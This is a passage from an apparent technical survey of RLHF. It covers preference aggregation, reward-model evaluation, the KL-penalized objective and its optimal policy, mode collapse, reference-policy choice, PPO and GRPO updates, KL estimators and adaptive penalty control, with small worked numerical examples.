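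But rankings of three are not always long enough either, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, illustrate with four answers. In one population, half the people rank them A, B, C, D and the other half B, A, D, C. In another population, the two orders are A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. Half of each population prefers A to B and half prefers C to D. The populations differ only in whether these are the same people, and a ranking must include all four answers to reveal that. In general, rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer answers cannot reliably identify k groups, so two groups already require rankings of four. (A record of which labeller made each comparison would supply some of the missing links.)

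Li and colleagues lengthen short rankings by generating extra responses with the base model and placing them at the bottom. This is a rough approximation, since in their check a trained ranking model scored just over 81% of the generated responses below the existing ones, which suggests that many of the rest were misplaced. Even so, they report average improvements of 43.7% in identifying the groups and 15.2% in predicting rankings over a single Plackett–Luce model or a mixture of Bradley–Terry models.

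A developer who uses a mixture still has to work out which group a new user belongs to, or how to weigh the groups against each other.

### Preference models without a reward

Another option is to drop the reward. A general preference model takes two responses and predicts the probability that people prefer the first, so it can represent a cycle. The simplest version puts both responses into a language model's input and trains it to predict which one people prefer. Zhang and colleagues describe two drawbacks of this version. The prediction can change when the responses swap places, and the number of predictions needed to compare every pair grows with the square of the number of responses.

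Their alternative represents each response as a vector instead of a single number. In two dimensions, the score for one response against another is the product of the vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from the first to the second. The logistic function turns this score into a probability. If C, B and A are placed at equal intervals around a circle of radius 0.89, each beats the next about 67% of the time, which reproduces the three labellers' cycle. Swapping two responses reverses the sign of the score, so the order of presentation cannot affect which one the model prefers. The network also processes each response only once. If one coordinate of every vector is the same constant, the score reduces to a difference in rewards, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

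Without a reward there is nothing to maximise, so training needs another goal. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes looking for a policy that no other policy beats:

max over π, min over π′, of P(π preferred to π′)

In the cycle, a policy that always answers C loses two-thirds of the time to one that always answers A. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins half of its comparisons against any opponent. If both players use this policy, they are at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. In practice, developers add a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that this makes the equilibrium unique.

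The Nash policy handles cyclic preferences well but does little for people with minority preferences. When 60% of people like detail, C beats both alternatives, so the equilibrium without a penalty is to answer C every time, just as with a fitted reward. Cai and Zheng (2026) show in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* that such a policy can gain almost nothing from offering the user several samples, because the samples may all be the same. They also prove that if the user picks their favourite from k samples, a more varied policy can guarantee a win rate of k/(k + 1) against any policy that offers one response, or two-thirds with two samples.

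### Whether test accuracy predicts a better policy

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it scores the better response higher on comparisons it was not trained on. RewardBench was the first widely used public test. Its successor, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct response and three incorrect ones, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Leading models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. When Malik and colleagues published RewardBench 2, the top model averaged 84.1%, with 96.7% on safety but 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter.

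One part of the test uses prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the differences among the correct answers. Ordinary accuracy would not reveal that a model strongly preferred red to green.

A reward model's accuracy predicts its usefulness well when it only has to choose among finished responses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven standard evaluations. The correlation between the models' RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the responses they selected was 0.87.

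The benchmark score is a much weaker guide to how well a reward model works in reinforcement learning. The same researchers trained a policy with each of 17 reward models, using the standard reinforcement learning algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO). Poor reward models gave poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave policies of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different starting model than the policy. The researchers advise developers to copy a top reward model's training recipe instead of downloading the model.

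Other results also suggest that a reward model's test score can be a poor guide to the quality of the policy trained with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between the original RewardBench scores of top models and the quality of the resulting policies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares three tests of personalised reward models, and the best has a rank correlation of only 0.37 with results after PPO. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to push the policy towards longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable. A test on fixed pairs can easily miss this tendency to lengthen answers.

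One reason for the gap is that accuracy ignores the size of the differences between rewards. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that reinforcement learning is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the policy is likely to produce. Suppose a reward model scores A, B and C at 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and a terrible answer D, which the policy almost never gives, at −5. The ranking is perfect, but the scores give the policy very little guidance about the answers it does give. Because the spread of scores that matters depends on the policy's probabilities, the same reward model can work well for one policy and badly for another.

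Reward errors also differ in how much harm they do, and some can help. In a simulation in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), the best answer had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. When the mediocre answer was much more probable at the start, training on the true rewards first concentrated the policy on that answer and then stalled. When the mediocre answer was wrongly given a reward of −1, the policy moved directly to the best one.

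The researchers then devised a version of accuracy that does not count a mistake if the rejected responses score below the policy's average, since training will usually make those responses less likely anyway. They tested it with 13 reward models and four language models of one to three billion parameters. It usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. The "true" reward in these tests came from another reward model, so the results do not directly measure what people would prefer.

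A reward model's accuracy can also fall during training, because the policy begins to produce responses unlike those the labellers compared. In a two-dimensional toy problem, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) started with a reward model that was accurate for the initial policy but quickly became less accurate as the policy changed. The true reward rose at first and then fell, a pattern known as overoptimization. Refitting the reward model, with more weight on the examples most relevant to the current policy, brought the policy close to the optimum in three rounds.

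Zhu and colleagues prove that more labels of the same kind do not always solve this problem. They construct a case with four answers, some of which the data hardly covers. A policy that picks the answer with the highest fitted reward then loses at least 0.1 in expected true reward, however many comparisons it has. Lowering the estimated rewards of the poorly covered answers shrinks the loss toward zero as the data grows. They see a penalty for moving away from the original policy as a practical way to get a similar effect.

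## Setting the objective: reward minus divergence from the reference policy

Once a reward model exists, the developer has to decide how far the policy may move in pursuit of its scores. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for divergence from the expected reward:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation is over responses y sampled from the policy π given the prompt x, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest J. The penalty coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat of divergence. With β = 1, a change that adds 0.1 nats of divergence increases J only if it raises the expected reward by more than 0.1.

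### Deriving the best policy

If the policy can be any probability distribution, the best one has an exact formula. Multiply each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescale so that the results sum to one:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses. To check that no other policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

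r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Now substitute this for the reward in J. The penalty is β times the average of log [π / π_ref], so the terms in log π_ref cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the only optimum, and every other policy scores lower than π* by β times its divergence from π*. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states the result in this form and calls it classical.

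In the three-answer example, the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the products are 0.5 × 1, 0.3 × 2.72 and 0.2 × 7.39, which add up to 2.79. Dividing each by 2.79 gives the third row below.

| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
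| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.000000005 | 0.00007 | 0.9999 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

Each additional nat of divergence adds less to the expected reward. The first 0.32 nats raise it by 0.65, while the next 0.59 raise it by only 0.41.

The arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards does not affect the best policy, because it also appears in Z(x) and cancels. The scale of the rewards does matter, because doubling them all has the same effect as halving β. A value of β copied from another project is therefore of little use unless the two reward models use similar scales.

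If the reference policy never gives a response, that response's probability stays at zero whatever its reward, because zero times exp(r/β) is zero. A language model normally gives every token some probability, so exact zeros are rare, but very small probabilities have nearly the same effect. A response with a reference probability of 10⁻¹² would need a reward of about 28 to become as probable as C with β = 1, or 4.6 with β = 0.1.

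Z(x), like the KL sum, has too many terms to compute for real responses. The formula describes the policy that training aims for, but the developer still needs an algorithm to reach it.

### How well the reasons for the penalty hold up

The clearest reason for the penalty is mathematical. Without it, the policy that maximizes expected reward always gives the top-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward function, because moving probability from any other response to the top-scoring one always raises the expected reward.

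For some tasks, such as translation, a single excellent answer may be enough. Korbak and colleagues reply that a range of answers lets a developer measure the model's uncertainty, and that a model's single most probable output is often poor. A real run can also stop long before it reaches the optimum. Lambert shows what he considers a healthy run of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with no divergence penalty. The reward kept rising over about a million sampled responses, while the divergence rose and then fluctuated.

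Developers also use the penalty because a reward model is reliable only near the responses it was trained on. Suppose the reference gives a terrible answer D 0.1% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 5. The policy that maximizes the objective then gives D 0.2% of the time with β = 5, 5% with β = 1 and 62% with β = 0.5. So the penalty can limit the effect of a scoring error, but only if β is large enough relative to the error.

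The penalty also measures distance from the reference policy, not from the labelled responses. The labelled responses are close to the reference policy if it generated them. But if they came from 17 other models, as in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a policy can stay close to its reference and still produce text unlike anything the reward model was trained on.

Even when the penalty helps, stopping training early may work about as well. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a finding that an explicit penalty increased the learned reward at a given divergence, but not the true reward.

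Another reason for the penalty is to keep the text fluent. Korbak and colleagues list experiments on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code in which training on reward alone made the output less fluent or less varied. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for variety that did not depend on the reference policy. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it was choosing between at each step, was 2,343 with the bonus and about 7 with the KL penalty. For the larger Llama-2-7B, the figures were 7.15 and 5.48.

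This comparison exaggerates the effect of removing the penalty, because a bonus for variety encourages gibberish. There are about 10¹¹³ possible responses of 24 tokens, nearly all of them nonsense, so a single sensible response would need a reward about 260 higher than the rest to make up half of the optimal policy's output. The reference policy supplies the information that most strings of tokens are not language.

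The evidence that the penalty preserves earlier skills is mixed. InstructGPT's developers used a KL penalty but still had to add pretraining text to the objective to repair losses on public language benchmarks. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026), which Lambert also describes, found that divergence from the original model on the new task predicted how much the model forgot of its earlier tasks (R² = 0.96). This is a good reason to stay close to the original model, but the paper also found that reinforcement learning tends to do so anyway, because it trains on the policy's own responses. For TMax, a model that works in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so its developers set β to zero.

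The remaining reason for the penalty is to preserve variety, and how much it preserves depends almost entirely on β. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum gives every response some probability as long as the reference does, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. That is strictly correct, but with β = 0.1, answer A has a probability of only five in a billion.

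### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Korbak and colleagues read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) takes the place of the likelihood, and the best policy is the posterior. With β = 1, the rewards count as evidence for A, B and C in the ratio 1 : 2.7 : 7.4, which turns the prior (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) into the posterior (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). With a smaller β, the same rewards count as stronger evidence.

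The same reading applies to strict rules. Suppose the developer wants the model never to swear, and A contains a swear word. The likelihood is 0 for A and 1 for B and C, so the posterior is (0, 0.6, 0.4). B is still 1.5 times as probable as C because neither breaks the rule.

A developer could also produce this distribution without training, by sampling from the reference and discarding every A. Korbak and colleagues consider the main advantage of their view to be that it separates choosing the target distribution from approximating it. When a trained policy behaves badly, the target may be wrong, or training may have failed to reach it. Reinforcement learning with the penalty is one way to approximate the target, and statisticians call this method variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof for an agent's whole sequence of states.

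The analogy is limited because the developer chooses β, whereas in ordinary Bayesian inference the data determine how strong the evidence is. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little help with choosing β and does not yet explain why, in earlier experiments, expected reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The optima in the table follow this pattern closely. For β = 5, 1 and 0.5, the gain in reward divided by the square root of the divergence is 1.12, 1.14 and 1.11. But these are end points for different values of β, while the experiments tracked a policy during training.

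Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for tuning language models. They say that maximising reward without the penalty leads to degenerate text, while methods that minimise divergence from a target without reinforcement learning work well. Their argument was stronger in 2022, before GLM-5 and Kimi K3 were trained successfully without the penalty, though largely on rewards that a program can check.

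### Inherited bias and lost variety

The best policy is a posterior with the reference policy as its prior, so it also inherits the reference's biases. Labellers with rewards of 0 for A and 2 for C choose C over A 88% of the time. With β = 1, the best policy gives C only 75% of the times it gives either A or C, because the reference favours A. If the reference gave A 99 times as often as C, the 75% would fall to 7%, even with a reward model that represented the labellers perfectly.

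Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this bias *preference collapse*, in which a reference policy that strongly favors one response leaves the alternative with almost no probability, even when some people prefer it. They prove that the policy reproduces the reward model's preferences only when β = 1 and the reference gives all responses equal probability. Replacing KL with another f-divergence does not remove the bias.

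Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B to see how lopsided real reference policies are. In most pairs, the reference gave one response nearly all of their combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible. If each token has probability 0.3, a response of 100 tokens is about 10⁵² times as probable as one of 200. We can't tell from that ratio which opinion the model usually expresses, because thousands of differently worded responses can express the same one. The pairs therefore show that the reference strongly affects the probabilities of individual responses, but they are weaker evidence that it suppresses minority opinions.

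To remedy this, Xiao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a bonus of −log π(y | x), which is larger for responses that the policy rarely gives. The average of this bonus over the policy's responses is the *entropy*, a standard measure of variety. The best policy then assigns each response a probability proportional to exp(r), which gives (0.09, 0.24, 0.67) in the example. This change led to the perplexity of 2,343, so they restricted the bonus to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference policy and kept the usual penalty for the rest.

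This version brought the policies 29% closer to the reward model's preferences on Llama-2-7B and 41% closer on OPT-1.3B, according to a divergence measure they designed for the purpose. On Llama-2-7B, it raised the average response length from 108 tokens to 254 at the same β. The divergence measure compares the policy with the reward model, so it does not measure whether people preferred the results.

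A small β causes the opposite problem, because the rewards then overwhelm the reference and small majorities become near certainties. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show that if a fraction p of people prefer a response to its only alternative, the best policy gives it a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × p^(1/β)

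They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds in the population's preferences to a power between 10 and 100. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives both responses equal probability, a preference of 80% to 20% becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%. In the earlier example where 60% of labellers liked detail, C beat A in 58% of comparisons, but under the same settings the policy would choose C over A about 96% of the time. These figures assume that training reaches the optimum and that the rewards keep the scale of the Bradley–Terry fit, so real policies may be less extreme.

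Slocum and colleagues give the example of a geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use classical methods and 40% use coordinates. If only coordinates work, a policy that nearly always uses the classical method will keep failing, however many attempts it gets. Loss of variety can also affect more ordinary tasks. When the researchers asked a DPO-trained model for short stories about a doctor and a relative, it often reused the doctor's name.

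Their solution splits the penalty in two. The negative of the KL divergence equals the policy's entropy plus the average log-probability that the reference gives to the policy's responses. One coefficient normally controls both parts. *Soft Preference Learning* gives the entropy its own coefficient, α, and keeps β for the reference, so that the best policy is proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α)

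With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the three probabilities are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.65, close to what we would expect from the labellers' preferences. But raising the reference probabilities to the power 0.1 also weakens the reference policy's protection against nonsense, since a probability of 10⁻¹² becomes 0.06. Slocum and colleagues did find that quality declined when α was too high, and that intermediate values worked best. On Mistral-7B, intermediate values gave more variety with a smaller loss of quality than raising the sampling temperature, which produced strings of non-words.

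They also point out that exaggerating a majority can be useful when the disagreement is noise. If 80% of labellers choose the correct answer and the rest make mistakes, the model has no reason to be wrong 20% of the time. The objective cannot distinguish mistakes from differences in taste, because both make the difference in reward smaller.

Researchers disagree about which part of the objective causes mode collapse. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL term, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the expected reward and argues that the penalty only counteracts the collapse. The table supports the second account for a fixed set of rewards, since raising β always moves the policy back towards the more varied reference. The remaining objection is that one coefficient has to control two things. The 2026 paper proposes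 dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that common outcomes lose their advantage and the penalty no longer has to prevent collapse.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2026) argues that the optimal policy under the usual objective loses variety, so a better training algorithm will not restore it. When two correct solutions earn the same reward, the optimal policy keeps their probabilities in the same ratio as the reference policy did. If the reference policy produced one 3,000 times as often as the other, the optimal policy will too, for any β. The researchers change the rewards so that the optimal policy gives substantial probability to all the good responses.

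A policy can also end up less varied than its target. The formula for π* assumes the policy can represent any distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a toy model that chooses each token from the previous one alone, with a reward of 1 for valid output and 0 for anything else. With β = 0.02, 99.6% of the output was valid on average, but the entropy had fallen almost to zero. In the same class of models, the policy with the lowest forward KL from the target was much more varied, but only 43% of its output was valid.

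### Reverse or forward KL

The penalty so far has been the reverse KL. A developer could use the forward KL instead, which averages over the reference's responses. The best policy then has a different formula, which *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives:

π*(y | x) = β × π_ref(y | x) / (λ − r(x, y))

Here λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The two penalties produce the same policy when β is large but very different policies when β is small.

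| β | Reverse KL (A, B, C) | Forward KL (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.43, 0.31, 0.26 | 0.43, 0.31, 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 0.21, 0.22, 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.000000005, 0.00007, 0.9999 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.95 |

As β falls, the weaker answers lose probability exponentially fast under the reverse penalty but only roughly in proportion to β under the forward one. The forward penalty therefore preserves the reference's answers much better, but it still lets probability concentrate on the top answer. The same paper proves that the combined probability of all answers except the top one is at most β times their combined reference probability, divided by the gap between the two highest rewards. In the example with β = 0.1, that limit is 8%. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* also finds that both penalties tend to give concentrated targets when they are weak or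 when correct answers earn equal rewards.

The forward penalty is much worse at keeping out unfamiliar responses, because it averages over the reference policy's answers, which hardly ever include such responses. In the earlier example, the reference gives the terrible answer D once in a thousand times, and the reward model scores it 5. With β = 1, the best policy gives D 5% of the time under the reverse penalty and 76% of the time under the forward one. This is a strong argument for the reverse penalty if a developer distrusts the reward model.

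Few experiments have compared the two directions of the KL divergence. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL worked better than forward KL for mathematical reasoning with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, probably because forward KL kept more variety than the task needed. By contrast, *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that the usual penalty allows a policy to settle on one line of reasoning when several are good. It proposes approximating the forward KL from a reward-based target over groups of sampled responses. The value of variety depends on the task, so one small experiment in mathematics does not show which direction is better for chat.

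### Choosing the reference policy

The reference policy is usually the SFT model, which is fluent and often produced the responses that the labellers judged. It works best as a reference when it already gives good answers reasonably often. If it puts nearly all its probability on a few answers, even a sensible change can incur a very large penalty. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested this outside language modelling by gradually reducing a reference policy's variability while keeping its average behaviour the same. The penalty and its gradients exploded, and learning slowed or failed.

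Some developers periodically replace the reference with the latest version of the policy. If training reaches the optimum each time, every round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β). Five rounds with β = 5 therefore give the same policy as one round with β = 1, and ten rounds give the same policy as one round with β = 0.5. The penalty keeps each step small but doesn't limit the total divergence from the original reference, so the developer has to decide separately when to stop.

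*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains why many small steps can still be better than one large one. In its example problem, the starting model needs at most six attempts on average to find the best answer. But basic reinforcement learning drives that answer's probability almost to zero while the expected reward keeps rising, and then takes exponentially many steps to recover it. Shang and colleagues' simulation stalled in a similar way after the policy concentrated on a mediocre answer.

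Penalizing divergence from the fixed starting model does not prevent this. A penalty weak enough to let the policy become nearly optimal is also too weak to protect the best answer during training. Resetting the reference allows a strong penalty in every round, and Huang and colleagues prove that this avoids the problem for a simplified class of policies. They expect the same collapse in real training, but their proof concerns a worst case. They report that ProRL and DeepSeek use such resets. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) instead changes the reference gradually, using a moving average of the policy.

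For long tasks with tools, Zhang proposes using the copy of the model that generated each response as the reference. In this kind of training, many workers generate responses with slightly outdated copies while the main model continues to learn. The proposal limits how far the main model moves from the copies that generated its current data, and it removes the need for a separate reference model, but it does not prevent gradual drift from the SFT model. Lambert reports that recent recipes for such tasks have made the same tradeoff, because instability there comes mainly from the mismatch between the generating copy and the main model. In TMax, this instability grew once a task passed ten turns and was absent below five.

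A developer can also use several references at once by adding up the KL penalties towards them, with weights that sum to one. A weighted sum of reverse KL penalties equals, up to a constant, a single penalty towards the references' weighted geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one, so the exact solution is simple. Le, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, use this weighted sum but describe an exact solution as difficult. They instead optimise a lower bound, which combines the references by a weighted harmonic mean.

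With either kind of mean, a low probability from one reference pulls the combined probability far down. If one model gives C a probability of 0.2 and another gives it 0.002, with equal weights, the geometric mean before rescaling is 0.02 and the harmonic mean is 0.004, whereas the ordinary average is 0.101. Adding references this way therefore tends to narrow the policy's choices. It can also destabilise training when the models disagree strongly, so Le and colleagues clip the extra references' log-probabilities to keep them near those of the starting model.

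Experiments on the method used DPO-style training and models of about 7 billion parameters. On the hardest of three small datasets, adding a second reference policy raised the accuracy of predicted preferences from 54.8% to 61.3% in one pairing of models, although results varied by about five points between runs. On general language benchmarks, the average gain over DPO with a single reference was 1.2%.

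## Running reinforcement learning with the penalty

Reinforcement learning uses samples to move towards the best policy, since nobody can compute the exact formula for real responses. One training step goes like this:

1. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished response.
3. The policy and the frozen reference each compute the log-probability of every token in the response.
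4. The program adds up the two sets of log-probabilities, multiplies the difference by β and subtracts it from the score.
5. An update makes responses with a high result more probable and responses with a low result less probable.

The fourth step gives the penalised reward, which Ziegler and colleagues wrote as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The average of the log-ratio over the policy's responses is the KL divergence, so the average of R is the objective J. The table shows the three-answer example with β = 1, at the start of training and after the policy has moved to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5).

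| Stage | Answer | Policy | Score | Log-ratio | Penalised reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.70 |
| Start | B | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.30 |
| Start | C | 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | +1.30 |
| Later | A | 0.2 | 0 | −0.92 | 0.92 | −0.11 |
| Later | B | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.03 |
| Later | C | 0.5 | 2 | +0.92 | 1.08 | +0.06 |

The penalty is zero at the start because the two models are identical. If the probabilities come from three adjustable scores, as in the SFT example, an average gradient step of size 1 changes the probabilities to about (0.37, 0.35, 0.28). By the later stage, the penalty has cancelled most of the differences in reward between the answers, so the updates are much smaller. At the optimum, all three answers have a penalised reward of 1.03, so the average update is zero.

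Real runs may stop well short of that point. Ziegler and colleagues tested this with a sentiment classifier as the reward, which let them estimate the best possible result by reweighting many samples from the reference policy. After 2 million sampled continuations, the length of their main runs, the trained policy still earned clearly less reward than the best policy at the same divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap.

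### What PPO and GRPO do with the signal

The last column of the table is the *advantage*, or how much better a response did than expected. PPO estimates the expected reward with a second network, called a critic, which predicts the final result from the text so far. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one with the group, so it doesn't need a critic.

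Suppose a GRPO group contains responses A, A, B and C, with scores of 0, 0, 1 and 2. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.83. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −0.90, −0.90, +0.30 and +1.51, and every token in a response receives that response's advantage. If all four responses had the same score, the policy would learn nothing from the group. Zhang points out that each method has a drawback: a critic has to keep up with a changing policy, while a group is slow to generate when one attempt at a task takes minutes.

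PPO and GRPO often make several updates from one batch of responses. Ziegler and colleagues went over each batch four times. After the first update, the policy differs from the copy that generated the responses. PPO therefore divides each token's current probability by its probability under that copy. It then uses clipping to remove the incentive to push this ratio beyond a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. If a token in a good response had a probability of 0.5 when the policy generated it, the incentive to raise that probability stops at 0.6. GRPO normally uses the same clipping.

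Clipping differs from the KL penalty because it compares the policy with a recent copy of itself, which is replaced with each new batch. If C were a single token and every batch raised its probability by 20%, C would go from 0.2 to 0.86 in eight batches without leaving the permitted range. The KL penalty would measure all of that movement because its reference stays fixed.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that PPO's limit on each update also made the policy's divergence from the initial policy grow much more slowly. The limit seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit penalty on that divergence, but the researchers could not explain why.

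### Estimating the divergence from one token

At each position, an exact KL divergence requires both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Most programs save memory by using only the token that the policy actually produced. John Schulman, one of PPO's inventors, described three ways to do this in a 2020 note. If ℓ is the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) for that token and w is the inverse ratio π_ref/π, they are:

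k1 = ℓ

k2 = ½ℓ²

k3 = ℓ + w − 1

If the policy gives the sampled token a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.25, k1 is log 2, or 0.69. k2 is half the square of k1, or 0.24, and k3 is 0.69 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.19.

To see which estimate is right on average, suppose the vocabulary has only one other token, with probability 0.5 under the policy and 0.75 under the reference. The true divergence is then 0.144 nats.

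| Estimator | First token sampled | Second token sampled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.69 | −0.41 | 0.144 |
| k2 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.161 |
| k3 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.144 |

Both k1 and k3 have the correct average, but k1 swings between positive and negative values, while k3 is never negative and varies much less here, so its graph is smoother. However, k3 can become very large when the policy samples a token that the reference strongly prefers. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the reference gives it 0.5, k3 is 493 on the rare occasions when that token appears, while k1 is −6.2.

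### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

A developer can subtract the estimate from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did, or add it to the loss as a separate term. These two methods can train the policy differently, even though they look equivalent.

When the penalty estimate is part of the reward, the program treats it as a fixed number and multiplies it by the gradient of the token's log-probability. When the estimate is in the loss, the program differentiates the estimate itself while holding the sampled token fixed. This second calculation leaves out how changing the policy changes the probability of sampling each token.

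In the two-token example, the true divergence rises by 0.27 for each unit increase in the log-odds of the first token. The average gradient from each estimator should match this:

| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| k3 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) proves in general that k1 gives the correct gradient on average when it is in the reward, and a gradient of zero on average when it is in the loss. A developer who puts k1 in the loss will therefore get no penalty on average, only extra noise, whatever the value of β. A graph of the divergence would not reveal the problem, because k1 measures the divergence correctly in either place.

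*EMA Policy Gradient* derives the other two results in the loss column. When used in the loss, k2 gives the correct gradient even though its value is wrong, while k3 gives the gradient of the forward KL instead of the reverse KL. The k3 result applies to the original version of GRPO, which puts k3 in the loss.

The difference between 0.25 and 0.27 is trivial, but it grows as the policy moves away from the reference. If the policy produces a token half the time and the reference produces it once in a million, the gradient of the reverse KL is 3.5 and that of the forward KL is only 0.5. So k3 in the loss is weakest, relative to the intended penalty, when the policy adopts text that the reference would almost never produce. A developer who relies on the penalty to prevent such text may need a larger β than they would expect from the reverse KL formula.

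The placement of the penalty also matters for whole responses, because an early token may lead the model into a passage to which the reference policy assigns very low probability. Putting k1 in the reward penalizes both the early token and the later ones, whereas a token-by-token penalty in the loss penalizes only the later ones.

Putting the penalty in the reward is not always better, though. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* notes that a log-ratio in the reward adds up to a KL penalty only if the advantage is a linear function of the reward. GRPO breaks this condition by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every response in a group earns the same score, only the penalties differ, and the division enlarges even tiny differences between them to the usual size for advantages.

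### Adjusting β during training

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β:

error = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and +0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

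Suppose the target is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 9. The error is 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the divergence stays that high, β doubles after 35 adjustments. At 6.6 nats, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. When the divergence is below the target, β falls and the policy can move further from the reference.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" set the target KL divergence from the reference policy at 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment. For summarisation, it used fixed penalty coefficients of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

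Later controllers use more techniques from engineering. *Pixelis* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, aims for 0.15 nats per token and tries to stay between 0.10 and 0.20. Its controller responds to the current error, the accumulated past error and the latest change in error. The researchers say this settles faster and overshoots less than responding to the current error alone.

A target set per token is hard to compare with one set per response unless the response length is known. Ziegler and colleagues' target of 6 nats was for responses of 24 tokens, which is 0.25 nats per token. A target of 0.15 nats per token is lower, but over a response of 500 tokens it adds up to 75 nats.

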